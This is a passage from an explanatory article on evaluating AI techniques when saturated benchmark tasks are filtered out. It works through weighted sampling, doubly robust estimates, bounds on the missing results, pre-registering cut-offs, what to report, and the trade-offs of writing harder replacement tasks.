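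Suppose a team has 100 tasks, 60 of them saturated. It tests the technique on only 52 tasks, the 40 unsaturated ones and 12 saturated ones picked at random. Each saturated task had a one-in-five chance of being picked, so each of the 12 counts five times. If the average gain is 15 points on the 40 tasks and 0.5 points on the 12, the estimated average gain for all 100 is (40 × 15 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 6.3 points.

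Weighting the remaining tasks can't correct results from an ordinary filter, because the tasks it dropped had no chance of being selected.

The team can also combine the sample with an item response model to get what statisticians call a *doubly robust* estimate. The model predicts the gain on every task, and the team uses the sampled results to correct the predictions. If the model had predicted a gain of 1.3 points on each saturated task, the sample would show that this was 0.8 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate would again be 6.3 points. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. The team knows the selection probabilities because it drew the sample itself, so the model's predictions don't have to be correct.

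A random sample is good for estimating an average but poor for finding a rare harm. If the technique causes failures on only one of the 60 saturated tasks, the sample will miss that task 80% of the time.

### Bounds on the missing results

When the results on dropped tasks are unavailable, anyone who knows the baseline scores on those tasks can calculate the lowest and highest possible average gain across all tasks. In the first constructed example, the seven tasks that the team kept gained 70 points in total, and the average gain across all ten tasks could be at most 7.6 points.

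At worst, each of the three dropped tasks fell from 98% to 0%, which gives an average change of (70 − 294) / 10 = −22.4 points. If the seven measured gains are exact, the true ten-task average lies between these bounds.

The distance between the bounds is 100 points times the share of tasks dropped, so it's 30 points here. If the team had dropped one task in 50, it would be only 2 points. Bounds are much less useful for headroom closed, which can be extremely negative on a saturated task, and for changes in log-odds, which have no limits.

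A small test can greatly narrow the range. Suppose the team runs the model with the technique on 20 prompts from each dropped task, and it passes all 60. With 95% confidence, the average failure rate on those tasks is then at most 4.9%, which raises the lower bound from −22.4 to 6.1 points. With one failure in the 60, the lower bound would be 5.3. If the 60 prompts are a fair sample, either result would rule out harm on the dropped tasks large enough to cancel the gain on the others.

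### What to report

If a team sets its filter's cut-offs after seeing the results, it can choose a filter that favors its technique, even unintentionally. It can prevent this by writing down the cut-offs before it sees the results, along with a plan to use separate runs for selecting tasks and measuring the baseline. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the PrepEval Protocol, a checklist for evaluation projects, stresses this kind of advance registration.

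The report should then give the number of tasks dropped at each end, their baseline scores, and the results with and without them. The team in the ten-task example could report that it dropped three tasks with baselines of 98% and none with low baselines. The average gain was 10 points on the seven tasks it kept, 1 point on the three it dropped, and 7.3 points over all ten, which it could also report. If it never tested the technique on the dropped tasks, it could give the bounds instead.

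Kelly and colleagues provide a partial example. They list how many question families each quality check removed, but the list starts with the 315 families that had already passed the filter against saturated tasks. They also repeat the analysis on only the 86 families whose original question all four human testers had solved. The difference between the most lenient and the strictest score then ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 points across models, compared with 7.6 to 80.1 points for all 136 families, so readers can see that this restriction made little difference.

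Publishing results for each item would let readers apply any filter they like. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs such data. Publishing the prompts themselves is risky because future models may train on them. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the rest private. A team with the same worry could publish the pass or fail result for every prompt under a code number, without the text.

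### The alternative of writing harder tasks

Most of these remedies take fewer resources than creating new tasks. In the ten-task example, bounds require no new answers, the small test requires 60, and running the technique on all the dropped prompts requires 300. Repeated tries multiply the number of answers, by six in Humanity's First Exam. In the 2026 study, pairwise judging of transcripts cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's group of models, but judging only a tenth of the questions, for about $6, was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

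Replacing saturated tasks also means writing extra ones, because some fail quality checks. Of the 315 complete families in Humanity's First Exam, 64 failed because too few human testers solved the original question, and an audit for ambiguity and other faults removed another 115, leaving 43%. At that rate, a team would have to write about 700 prompts to replace the 300 it had dropped. The replacements may soon become saturated too. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting questions in July 2026, and by November the best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on one try.

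Harder tasks are still worth the effort when a team wants to know how a technique works on hard problems or to tell very capable models apart, because no analysis of easy tasks can provide that evidence. Rewriting existing questions may take less effort than writing new ones. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a method for rewriting questions to fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty. Adding three rewritten questions to a benchmark reduced the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. For most benchmarks, they estimated difficulty from the answers of only 12 models, but they report that the estimates stayed stable when they left out any one model.

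Sun and colleagues also prove that gaps in task difficulty limit what a benchmark can detect. If a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, a team can miss the improvement however many times it repeats the test. A team can miss a decline for the same reason. If it replaces its easiest tasks with harder ones, it opens a gap at the easy end, and it can't tell whether the technique has made the model worse there, no matter how many times it runs the new tasks.
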